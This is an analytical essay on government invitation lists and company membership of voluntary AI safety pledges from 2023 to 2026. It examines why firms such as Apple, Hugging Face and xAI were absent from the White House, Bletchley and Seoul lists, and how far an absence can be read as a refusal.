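# Who was asked and who refused: government invitation lists and company membership of voluntary AI pledges, 2023–2026

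## Why a company may be missing from a pledge

Since 2023 several governments have announced voluntary pledges on artificial intelligence, which are published sets of promises that companies adopt without a legal duty to do so, such as testing their models before release or guarding them against theft. Jeff Zients, then White House chief of staff, promised to use every federal lever to enforce one such pledge, but said the country also needed legislation (Michigan Public, *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI*, 2023). President Trump called a later pledge "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Each pledge has a signatory list, which consists of the companies that the organisers announce as signatories.

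On July 21, 2023, the White House announced seven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Android Authority singled out Apple as the industry leader that was "notably missing". AppleInsider's *AI companies pledge to safety commitments at White House* acknowledged that the reason was unclear, but said the absence raised questions about Apple's stance on AI safety. Apple's absence is evidence that it was unwilling to sign only if someone asked it to, and the list of signatories does not show whether anyone did.

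People often call a company that is missing from a pledge a holdout, which implies that it chose not to join, and they tend to do so whether or not they have evidence of a choice. A company that refused can be asked why, but if nobody approached it, the government should be criticized for leaving it out. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, made that criticism in the Michigan Public report, saying that big firms like these arrangements because the rules will suit them, while "the newcomers don't have a say".

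### From choosing companies to announcing names

The convener is the government or other body that organises a pledge. It generally decides which companies to approach, settles the text with some or all of them, and announces the names of the members, often at an event with cameras. The invitation list is the set of companies that the convener asked to sign. Conveners seldom publish this list, though a few programmes have recorded their invitations.

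The White House's fact sheet for the July 2023 pledge, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), is fairly typical. It names 20 foreign governments that the White House consulted about the commitments. It calls the seven companies "leading" but doesn't explain how the White House chose them or whether it had asked anyone else.

A company may be missing from a pledge because officials never thought of it or judged its models too weak to matter. It may have joined the talks and left over one clause, or its lawyers may still have been reading the final text on the day of the ceremony. These cases all look the same from outside. Presumably neither side is keen to explain, since a convener gains little by advertising a refusal and a company that declined quietly has little reason to start a public argument about safety.

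Sometimes a company, rather than the convener, asks others to sign. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge of September 2026, apparently began with a company. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had at a state dinner. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg then circulated a draft before a White House lunch, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support among the guests. When a chief executive circulates the draft, even the officials probably lack a clear record of who was asked to sign and who only heard about the plan.

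### Four statuses of an absent company

A *stated refusal* is a company's own public statement that it will not sign. This is the easiest status to establish, since the statement is the evidence. In July 2025, Meta publicly refused to sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Kroet (2025) quoted Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, as saying that the company had reviewed the code and "won't be signing it". He cited legal uncertainty and measures that he said went well beyond the law. An unnamed official's remark that a company "wasn't interested" would not meet this standard even if it were true, because it is the convener's account and not the company's.

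An *unexplained non-signature* is the status of a company that had the chance to sign, did not, and gave no public reason. This label requires evidence that the company had the chance, such as a published call for signatures or a statement from the convener or the company that a request went out. The company may object to the text, be waiting for its rivals, or have signed something similar elsewhere and seen no point in a second promise.

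A company may also be missing because it has not yet announced its decision. When Meta refused to sign the EU code, Google and Anthropic had not stated their positions, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Anyone who counted silence as refusal that day would have recorded all three companies as refusing. Anthropic then announced that it would sign, as Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU’s AI Code of Practice* reported.

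A *confirmed non-invitation* requires the convener or the company to say that the company was not invited, and it must be clear what the invitation would have been for. In May 2023 the White House held a meeting on AI with the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but left out Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Fortune (2023) relayed an official's explanation, first given to CNN, that the meeting was for companies "currently leading in the space", especially in consumer products. This is good evidence that Meta was not invited to the meeting, but it is not evidence about whether Meta was invited to join a pledge.

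All other absences have *unknown status*, meaning that no public record shows whether anyone asked the company. This is the default, and the only evidence for it is a search that finds no such record. Writers often replace this label with a guess, perhaps because it is unsatisfying to apply to a famous company. The status changes once someone produces a document or says on the record whether the company was asked.

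### Invitations to events

Much of the public evidence about who was involved concerns meetings, dinners and summits. Newspapers can get guest lists for these events more easily than correspondence about a pledge's text, so the guest list becomes a poor substitute for the list of companies invited to sign.

A guest list can be much longer than the list of signatories, as it was at the lunch of September 29, 2026, where the accord was agreed. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reported 31 confirmed guests, including the vice president, the treasury secretary, several investors, and the heads of companies such as Micron and ServiceNow. Rugaber and colleagues counted six company leaders who signed: those of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other 25 guests did not sign, but that does not mean they refused.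 For example, the treasury secretary did not represent a company, and venture investors have no models to audit.

Stan reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, both attended. Neither company signed. The men's attendance shows that the White House wanted them there. It doesn't show that their companies declined to sign, though it makes that inference more tempting. Evidence of refusal would have to include a statement from the companies, or from whoever was collecting signatures, that someone had asked them to sign the accord. It is also unclear whether inviting Amazon's founder counts as inviting the company.

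A company left out of a government meeting may still sign a later pledge. The White House left Meta out of its May 2023 meeting, but Meta was one of the seven signatories eleven weeks later. Amazon and Inflection also signed, though their chief executives had not been among the four at that meeting.

It can be hard to confirm even whether someone was invited to an event. In September 2025 President Trump hosted a dinner for technology executives, and PBS described Elon Musk as "notably absent from the guest list". Musk wrote on social media that he was invited but could not come, while early reports suggested that he was not on the list, as Fortune (2025) noted. Reporters had seen the guest list for that dinner, but requests to sign a pledge usually come by telephone and private e-mail, so a company's account of them is harder to check.

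### Closed invitations and open calls

How much readers can infer from a company's absence depends heavily on the admission rule. Under a *closed invitation*, only companies that the convener approaches can sign at launch, while an *open call* lets any company that meets published conditions sign. Every eligible company missing after an open call had the chance to sign, so its status is either a stated refusal or an unexplained non-signature, though a small company that never heard of the call had that chance only in a formal sense. After a closed invitation, an absent company's status is unknown until someone discloses whether it was invited.

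Some conveners tell companies whom to contact about joining but don't set out full conditions. The Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord*, which lists 27 companies, ends with an e-mail address for anyone who wants to know how to sign, so a company at least had somewhere to write. The American framework of August 2026 for testing models before release is far less open. Taking part is voluntary, but the White House planned to share the details only with a select group of companies, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Companies outside that group can hardly be said to have declined, since they would not have seen the terms.

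In a mixed case, a convener starts with a closed list and later lets others in. When reporters asked in July 2023 whether more companies would join the first seven, officials did not confirm it. One said that others might choose to join and "we welcome them choosing", but there were no published conditions for joining and no address for applying. In September the White House (2023) announced eight more companies. The commitments that companies made around the Seoul AI summit of May 2024 also gained signatories after launch, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twenty.

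A late signature shows that a company was willing to sign by then, but not why it was missing at the launch. The convener may have first asked in the second round, or may have asked in the first and waited months for the company to agree.

### How many absences are refusals

Some arithmetic shows how misleading a signatory list can be under a closed invitation. Suppose the convener asks a share *a* of the eligible developers, and a share *r* of those it asks declines. Refusals then come to *ar* of the whole pool, and the developers that nobody asked come to 1 − *a*. Both groups are absent from the list. So the share of all absences that are refusals is

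*ar* / (*ar* + 1 − *a*)

In an invented case, a convener asks 8 of 24 eligible developers to sign and 1 declines, leaving 7 signatories. Here *a* is 1/3 and *r* is 1/8, so *ar* is 1/24, 1 − *a* is 16/24, and the formula gives 1/17. Of the 17 absent developers, only one refused. An observer who treats every absence as a refusal will report that 71% of eligible developers turned the pledge down, when the refusal rate among those asked was 12.5%.

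If the convener instead asks all 24 eligible developers and they decline at the same rate, three are absent, all by choice. The number of absent companies falls from seventeen to three while the number of refusals rises from one to three, so the number of absences is not even a rough guide to how much resistance a pledge met. At this refusal rate, refusals would make up most of the absences only if the convener asked more than eight in nine of the eligible developers.

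An outside reader is worse off than this, because the reader knows neither *a* nor *r*. All that the announcement gives is the number of signatories. If seven of 24 eligible developers sign, each row below is consistent with what the public sees:

| Developers asked | Refusals | Refusal rate among those asked | Refusals as a share of the 17 absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 6% |
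| 12 | 5 | 42% | 29% |
| 16 | 9 | 56% | 53% |
| 24 | 17 | 71% | 100% |

The pool of 24 is the least certain part of the formula, because someone has to decide which companies are eligible. Frontier developers, companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability, are the obvious candidates, but the White House's second round in 2023 also included Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, which few people would have put in that group. The wording of the pledge had changed too. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the July version covered models more powerful than the current industry frontier, while the September version used a company's own most advanced model as the standard. The later wording could bind a company well behind the leaders, so the set of plausible signatories grew.

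The share of absences due to refusal depends a good deal on the pool of companies considered. With 8 companies asked and 1 refusal, that share is 20% for a pool of 12 and about 1% for a pool of 100.

A published threshold lets outsiders at least estimate which developers have passed it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used 10^25 floating-point operations, a figure given in the AI Safety Newsletter's *EU Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Outsiders cannot make this estimate for the American testing framework, because the government has classified the threshold and shares it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

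The other weakness is that conveners do not pick companies at random. An official who wants many signatories on announcement day may sound companies out beforehand and send no formal request to those that seem reluctant. A company that would have refused is then recorded as never asked, and *r* understates reluctance across the industry. In the worked example, the sixteen developers that nobody approached might all have signed or all have refused. The bias could also run the other way if a convener concentrates on the most reluctant companies because their signatures are worth the most. Only the invitation list and some account of the conversations before it would show which of these happened.

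## The White House list of 2023 and 2024

The first American pledge grew out of a meeting to which Arati Prabhakar, then director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, invited the chief executives of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Reporters obtained a copy of the invitation for Axios' *Top AI CEOs will meet at White House* (2023). In it, Prabhakar proposed "a frank discussion of the risks we each see" in AI development, and of ways to reduce them. In the passage that Axios printed, she did not ask the companies to sign or promise anything.

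### The meeting of May 4, 2023

Vice President Kamala Harris led the meeting, and nine other senior officials attended, according to the White House readout (2023). President Biden dropped by to tell the executives that they had to make their products safe before releasing them. The readout includes only one promise from the four companies, whose chief executives "committed to continue engaging with the Administration".

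On a press call the evening before, a senior official described the four companies as being "at the forefront of AI innovation", according to a transcript published by the White House (2023). Officials did not elaborate. Eleven reporters asked questions, but none asked how the White House had picked the four companies. Their questions covered European regulation, medical devices, intellectual property, a hacker convention and what earlier invention AI could be compared to.

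*The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn't invited* (Mollman, 2023) compares the official reason for leaving out Meta with Meta's account of itself. An official said the meeting was for companies "currently leading in the space", especially in consumer products. Zuckerberg had said "A.I." more than 20 times while opening an earnings call the week before. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had said that the company had one of the world's leading research institutes and would commercialize its generative AI by December. If the official meant the consumer test seriously, Bosworth's timetable explains the omission fairly well, because Meta had plenty of research in May 2023 but had not yet commercialized its generative AI.

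Mollman also recalled an earlier case in which the White House gave a more useful answer. In August 2021, Biden announced electric vehicle targets without Tesla present, and Elon Musk remarked that it seemed odd that the company wasn't invited. Jen Psaki, then press secretary, pointed out that the carmakers standing with the president were the three largest employers of United Auto Workers members. People disputed whether that was a good reason, but anyone could look up the union's membership and see that Tesla did not qualify. Outsiders have no similar way to check whether a company is "currently leading in the space".

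### From four companies to seven

The four companies that attended the meeting signed the pledge 78 days later, together with Amazon, Inflection and Meta. It is hard to tell when those three entered the talks.

Officials were working on a pledge by June. Fortune (2023) reported that month that chief of staff Jeff Zients's office was preparing federal action on AI, that top officials were meeting two or three times a week, and that the administration wanted commitments from companies. Diamond (2023) reported in *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* that the companies and the White House worked out the text in a back-and-forth that began with the May meeting. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, managed the process.

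The most specific date comes from a radio conversation on the day of the announcement. In *Biden and tech leaders announce commitments to manage artificial intelligence*, Shivaram (2023) said the seven companies had worked with the White House on the commitments for ten weeks. Counting back gives May 12. If this holds for all seven, officials brought Meta into the drafting about a week after leaving its chief executive out of the meeting. But Shivaram was giving a round number on air and may have meant only the companies involved from the start. Meta could have joined at almost any point between early May and mid-July.

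The four companies from the May meeting had more contact with officials than the public schedule showed, because the White House held a second meeting with them, on cybersecurity, at their request. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reported that executives from OpenAI and Microsoft were also among those who met Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, in April. Neuberger urged the companies to consider watermarking AI-generated material, and the July text included watermarking. A company that joined in July would have found much of the agenda already fixed and so had less influence over it.

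One executive represented each signatory at the announcement on July 21. Smith's *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023* (2023) records that Biden spoke for about five and a half minutes and left without answering a question. The executives followed him out. In one of many company statements to the press that day, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, welcomed "this White House-led process". FedScoop and CNET's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon Pledge AI Safety and Security at White House* (2023) together printed remarks from all seven companies, but no executive described in them how the invitation had come.

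### How officials explained the choice

No official seems to have given a criterion for choosing the seven. When a host asked Shivaram why the White House had started with these agreements, she answered that officials believed the seven were "the ones leading in AI development". This reporter's paraphrase is about the closest the coverage comes to a stated reason. Reed, who was in the best position to explain the choice, told CNN that he had pressed the companies to make the commitments "as robust as possible", but in the quotations that Diamond published he did not discuss why these companies were chosen.

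"Leading" could refer to the capability of a company's models, its number of users or its spending, and each would produce a different list. Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a better argument for the choice than the officials did. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (Scharre, Depp and Fist, 2023), he wrote that the seven companies included most of the actors with the expertise and supercomputers to build frontier systems. Someone could at least apply that criterion, but Fist was an outsider judging the list after the event, and by saying "most" he allowed that the White House had missed some.

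The text of the pledge provides a rough check on whether officials were using a test of this kind. The July version covered only models beyond the industry frontier. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* quotes the pledge's examples of that frontier, which were OpenAI's GPT-4 and its image generator DALL-E 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan. These models come from four of the seven signatories.

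Microsoft is easy to explain, since it was using OpenAI's technology in its search engine. Meta had released Llama 2 only that month, perhaps too late for the drafters. Inflection is harder to explain on this basis. The examples were not meant to be complete, so they don't rule out a capability test, but no one could have worked out the list of signatories from them.

### Two official lists of leading developers

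The White House had published another list of leading AI developers in a fact sheet on the day of the May meeting. Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI were to open their models to a public evaluation at DEF CON, a large hacker convention held in August. Scale AI, which mainly supplies data and testing for other companies' models, had built the evaluation platform. The table sorts companies by their place in that fact sheet and by when they signed the pledge.

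| Place in the fact sheet of May 4, 2023 | Signed July 2023 | Signed September 2023 | Signed July 2024 | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the meeting and in the evaluation | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | | | |
| In the evaluation only | | Nvidia, Stability AI | | Hugging Face |
| Supplier of the evaluation platform | | Scale AI | | |
| Not named | Amazon, Inflection, Meta | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Palantir, Salesforce | Apple | xAI and many others |

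All four companies from the meeting signed in July, as did three companies that officials had not named in May. The three other developers in the evaluation did not sign, although officials had called them "leading" eleven weeks earlier.

The comparison is weaker if the White House did not choose the companies in the evaluation, and it may not have. Officials called the companies' participation an "independent commitment", and the event took place at the AI Village, a part of the convention that the government does not run. Perhaps the organizers approached developers and these seven agreed. The fact sheet is still good evidence that officials knew of Hugging Face, Nvidia and Stability AI and thought well enough of them to announce their names, so it is unlikely that they left the three out of the July list through ignorance. Officials may have asked the three and received no answer in time,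 decided to keep the first group small, or judged that the text did not suit these companies.

### The second round

On September 12, 2023, Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed the commitments, bringing the total to fifteen companies. Zients and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, hosted their representatives at the White House. The White House called the eight "leading AI companies" in its fact sheet, as it had the first seven, and again gave no criterion. Palantir's Akash Jain, quoted in FedScoop's *Eight more tech companies join White House commitment to manage AI risks* (2023), also used the phrase "leading AI companies" and praised the administration for making the subject a priority, but did not mention how Palantir came to be included.

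The pledge changed in the 53 days between the rounds. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has the new scope, which depended on each company's own best model. It also has a new sentence in its opening paragraph, recognizing that "different AI actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles" in developing AI. That sentence is not in the July text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which goes straight from the legal purpose of the commitments to how long they will last.

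Both changes seem to have been made for the companies about to sign. Under the July scope, most of what Salesforce or Adobe promised about particular models would have had no effect unless they built a model more powerful than GPT-4. The sentence about roles helps a company such as Scale AI, whose main business was not building models. Even so, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* argues that some of the promises, such as guarding model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), were inappropriate for signatories that largely do not develop models. If the drafters did rewrite the text for the second group, some of the eight may have been missing in July because the first version had little relevance to them, rather than because they refused or were snubbed.

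It is also unclear whether a company had to be American. Officials spoke of "four American companies" in May, and *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) reported commitments from "seven U.S. companies" in July. A year later the White House (2024) called all fifteen companies "leading U.S. AI companies". But Cohere is based in Toronto and Stability AI in London. Either nationality was never a condition, or officials applied it loosely to two companies that did business in the United States.

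### Hugging Face

Hugging Face was the only company in the May evaluation that never signed the pledge. It runs the main website where developers share open models, which anyone can download. There seems to be no public record of the White House asking it to sign or of the company declining, so it is unknown whether it refused or was never asked.

None of the obvious explanations accounts well for Hugging Face's absence from the list. The company was neither foreign nor obscure. *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (Delangue, 2023), presented to a House committee four weeks before the first seven companies signed, described it as "based in the U.S." It was more of a platform than a frontier developer, but Scale AI, which signed, was not a frontier developer either. The pledge also allowed open models. Signatories agreed to release weights only when they intended to and had considered the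 security risks, and Meta and Stability AI, which publish weights, both signed.

Hugging Face may have refused to sign. A company whose mission is to "democratize good machine learning" might well have disliked a text that treats unreleased weights as something to lock away. It might equally have been happy to sign but never been asked. Its resemblance to several of the signatories makes its absence more puzzling, but doesn't make a refusal more likely than an oversight.

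### Apple

Reporters noticed Apple's absence most, and the later record contains more about it than about the other absences. Android Authority's *Google, Microsoft, and more commit to AI safety at White House* (2023) referred to "Apple's choice to skip this meeting" but offered no evidence that Apple had been invited. AppleInsider described Apple as missing from "the talks".

These phrases conflate the July 21 ceremony, the ten weeks of negotiation and the pledge. The mistake was easy to make because the companies at the ceremony were exactly those that had signed. If the White House invited only signatories, then Apple did not skip the ceremony, and the question is whether anyone had offered it the text of the pledge.

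In a comment under the article, an AppleInsider reader suggested an innocent explanation, that Apple had announced no AI product of this kind. Another reader objected that many Apple products used machine learning, including for autocorrect. Both had a point, but the pledge concerned generative models, and in July 2023 the public evidence that Apple was building one consisted of press reports, a few days old, about an internal chatbot. The White House had started its talks with companies in May, when an official listing companies with generative products, particularly for consumers, would have had no reason to include Apple.

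The scope of the July text is another reason to doubt that Apple's absence reflected its views on safety. Fist pointed out that the commitments covered only systems more capable than GPT-4. Unless Apple's rumoured chatbot was going to beat GPT-4, the company could have signed without subjecting it to the promised tests, so it would have gained little by refusing. A company as secretive as Apple might still have objected to sharing information about risks with its rivals, or to the publicity.

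Apple signed in July 2024, a year and five days after the first group. The White House announced this in one sentence of a fact sheet about its executive order on AI, without explaining the timing. In Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI*, Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser for AI, said that Apple had presented its big AI products in June and that signing was "a natural outgrowth of that". He was referring to Apple Intelligence, a set of generative features that Apple had announced but not yet released.

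Buchanan's remark fits at least three histories:

- The White House did not ask Apple in 2023, because it had no generative product, and asked once it announced one.
- The White House asked in 2023, and Apple replied that it would wait until it had something to which the promises could apply.
- Apple approached the White House itself in 2024, when a signature had become useful for presenting a new product.

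The first is perhaps the most natural reading, since it assumes the fewest unreported conversations. But Buchanan was explaining why Apple signed when it did, and he did not say whether anyone had asked it before. Apple does not appear to have addressed the question publicly either. It is therefore unknown whether Apple was asked between July 2023 and July 2024, and the timing of its signature is only weak evidence that it was not. The signature does show that by mid-2024 Apple did not object in principle to making such promises.

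Elon Musk's company xAI raises the same problem. Seamans, in *Making Sense of Tech Companies’ AI Commitments to the White House*, called both Apple and xAI "notably absent" from the first seven. CNET reported that xAI "wasn't part of the discussion", which could mean the talks or only that day's meeting. Musk had announced the company on July 12, nine days before the ceremony and about two months after the talks began, so there was hardly time to include it. Timing doesn't explain why xAI was still missing when the White House added eight companies in September and Apple in July 2024. xAI never signed the Biden pledge, although it signed the accord of September 2026. Indifference to the risks is not an obvious explanation, since Musk had signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause of at least six months in AI development.

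### Established firms and newcomers

The sharpest criticism of how the White House made its list came from Victor Menaldo, who complained in the Michigan Public report that big firms shape such rules while newcomers have no say. Shivaram reported a similar worry from other experts, who thought the arrangement gave large corporations a head start in setting the agenda and could limit smaller startups.

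The first half of the complaint has some merit. The companies negotiated the text with officials for weeks, and the scope of the July pledge exempted every model they were then selling. Officials also conceded to CNN that some of the companies were already doing some of what they promised. The pledge required very little change from its first signatories, though officials may have accepted those terms to get signatures quickly.

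The second half of Menaldo's claim depends on what counts as a newcomer. Seamans counted Anthropic, Inflection and OpenAI as startups among the seven, and Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September. So the White House did include young companies, but they already had money and famous models or customers. Menaldo's point is more persuasive if it is about the hundreds of smaller developers that had neither.

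It is less clear that being left out hurt them. A voluntary pledge puts no duty on companies that don't sign it, so a small developer that nobody asked could carry on as before. The harm would come later, if Congress or an agency turned the pledge into law. That fear was reasonable, since Reed called the pledge "a bridge to where we need to go" and said that outside testing would help prepare the way for government oversight. O'Brien and Miller reported that some experts and upstart competitors feared the regulation under discussion would favour OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, because smaller companies could not afford to comply.

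As a model for legislation, the September change in scope would have been worse for newcomers. The July version would have spared small developers almost entirely, because their systems were nowhere near the frontier. The September version covers a startup's new model whenever it outperforms the startup's previous one, however weak both are. Cohere or Stability AI may have asked for the new wording, or officials may simply have wanted the second group's promises to have some content. Either way, the smaller developers outside the talks had no part in a revision that could have burdened them heavily.

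### Civil society and open models

Other critics objected to companies being the main negotiators. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, accepted that technology leaders should take part, but thought they "should not be leading the conversation" and wanted to hear from people without a profit motive. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, said that "a closed-door deliberation with corporate actors" was not enough. She connected the choice of participants with the content of the pledge, which she thought listed problems that were "comfortable to business as usual" and left out others, such as competition.

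Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) lists omissions that support her. The companies made no promises about disclosing their training data, paying the owners of copyrighted work or protecting jobs, all of which could have cost them money. Officials may have decided to leave these subjects to Congress, so the omissions don't prove that the companies kept them out. But artists or trade unions would surely have raised these subjects if they had been negotiating the text.

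The administration also met with civil rights and union leaders and sought advice from AI safety and ethics experts outside the industry. In June, Biden met in San Francisco with critics of the technology companies, including Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. A month later Steyer commended the White House for taking a step but warned that many technology companies "offer a lot of lip service". The companies could change the wording of the pledge, but there is no sign that Steyer or the other advocates could.

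An article in Tech Policy Press made a related objection, that partnership with civil society and oversight by it were "notably absent in the text". This is slightly too strong for the September version. In its promise on sharing information, companies undertake to engage with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate", though this gives outside groups no power to check anything.

Commentary from the Center for a New American Security argued that the pledge was too permissive on open models. Paul Scharre, the center's executive vice president, called the wording on the release of weights "a gaping hole". He noted that someone had put a version of Llama 2 without its safeguards online within a day of its release by Meta. Fist added that many of the other promises would lose much of their value if companies could publish the weights of frontier systems. This criticism is relevant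 to the choice of companies because the White House had included Meta, which had just published Llama 2's weights. Stricter wording might have kept Meta off the list, so officials who wanted a broad group of signatories had a reason to leave it loose.

### Whether a company could join unasked

Officials could answer the charge that they had chosen a select group by pointing out that they had said other companies were welcome. The official who said this also spoke of "an obligation to live up to the standards of safety, security and trust". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that he looked forward to broad adoption by the industry.

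A company that wanted to act on the general welcome would have had trouble finding out how to join, and neither the September text nor the fact sheet for the second round explained it. In the fact sheet, the White House wrote that it had "secured" the second round of commitments, which suggests that officials had sought them. No company is on record as joining in response to the general welcome, though Apple may have made the first approach in 2024.

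A developer could still have copied the eight promises onto its own website, since the text was public. CNET noted in July that Adobe was already labelling images from its Firefly AI tools as AI-generated, two months before it signed. But to get on the White House's list, a company had to reach the right official, which was much easier for a company with lobbyists in Washington than for a small developer without them.

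## How the UK and South Korea assembled the Seoul list

The British government published more than the White House did about the companies it was dealing with. Before hosting the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023, it gave some reasons for its choice of guests, and shortly before the summit opened it released the names of the organizations attending. The following May, at a second summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge with sixteen signatories. Readers can compare the two lists to see which Bletchley guests signed, but neither government seems to have disclosed whom it asked to sign.

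### Choosing guests for Bletchley Park

Matt Clifford, head of the startup investor Entrepreneur First and a leading planner of the first summit, wrote that it would have about 100 attendees, which meant "very tough decisions about invitations". UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that many startups and investors wanted to come, but that companies would get in only if they were "building the most powerful models". Clifford denied that the organizers wanted to "pull up the drawbridge" and claimed that the aim was proper scrutiny of companies whose systems could be dangerous. On that view, startups lost nothing by being left out, because an invitation was more an obligation to face scrutiny than a privilege.

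The UK government (2023) described the test differently in an introduction to the summit, where it wrote of companies and others "who have already done thinking in this area". That wording would favour a small firm with a good safety team over a large one that had ignored the subject. When a member of Parliament asked whether the organizers had invited BGI Group, a Chinese genomics company, the minister Paul Scully replied that the government had "actively considered national security" in its decisions, but didn't say whether BGI had been invited (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). BGI isn't on the published guest list, though a genomics company would probably have failed Clifford's test anyway.

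The UK government's guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 40 entries for industry. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 20 with headquarters in the United States. It classed 34 of the 40 as technology companies, 18 of them large established firms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended, as did Alibaba and Tencent, so the security test did not exclude Chinese companies as such.

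Clifford's test doesn't explain the whole list. Darktrace sells cybersecurity, Helsing makes defence technology and techUK is a trade association, and none was building the most powerful models. After the summit another minister, Saqib Bhatti, described the guests as companies at the frontier together with academics, civil society and "wider industry" with a stake in safe development, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). That description fits the list better, but it is so broad that almost anyone would qualify.

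Asked for both the invitation list and the attendance list, Bhatti pointed to the attendance list and did not mention the invitation list. Two months later, in an answer in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2024), he explained that the published list named organizations that had confirmed their attendance beforehand. The list therefore does not distinguish developers that turned down Bletchley from those that Britain never invited.

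### Complaints about the guest list

For most of October 2023, critics complained that they could not see the list. Byline Times (2023) reported that The Citizens, a non-profit that works on data rights and disinformation, had tried and failed to get it from the government. UKTN's *Leaving out startups will undermine AI Safety Summit* (2023) made a similar complaint little more than a week before the summit, and objected to the omission of young companies. Startups and scaleups eventually got 16 of the 34 technology places, but UKTN found that they tended to be the older and larger ones.

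On October 30 more than 100 civil society organizations sent the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, a letter coordinated by Connected by Data, the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress. According to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), they told him that the summit had marginalized the "communities and workers most affected by AI" while a few corporations sought to shape the rules.

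This complaint is only partly right. The guest list included the AI Now Institute, whose executive director had criticized the White House's closed-door talks, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI systems. But it included no trade union, so the complaint is right about workers.

### The smaller group on the second day

On November 2 a much smaller set of companies met representatives of ten countries and the European Union to discuss safety tests for new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists them as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. No Chinese company was among them, although Alibaba and Tencent were on the summit's guest list.

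Britain did not list China's government among the "like-minded" participants in that day's senior meeting and declined to explain why. The Japan Times (2023) reported that China's science ministry then announced that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended, so the official list evidently left out a participant.

### The commitments of May 21, 2024

The sixteen companies that signed at the launch were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China.

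Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which severe risks from a model became intolerable and explain how it would keep the risks below them. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy" the model. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policy documents, reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

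The two governments announced that they had "secured" these promises, the word the White House had used for its second round. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), called the sixteen "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". It did not explain how the governments had drawn up the list, whether any company had declined or how others might join, and the pledge has no clause on joining. People from thirteen of the sixteen signatories contributed statements to the announcement, but none described how their company had been approached.

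### What officials disclosed about invitations

No invitation list for the pledge appears to be public, at least in English. Official documents give slightly more detail about invitations to meetings. Before the summit, the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) said the hosts would invite a "select number of global industry leaders" to an online session to report on how they were fulfilling commitments made at Bletchley. This was an invitation to speak rather than to sign the pledge, and it would have made little sense for a company that had made no commitments at Bletchley.

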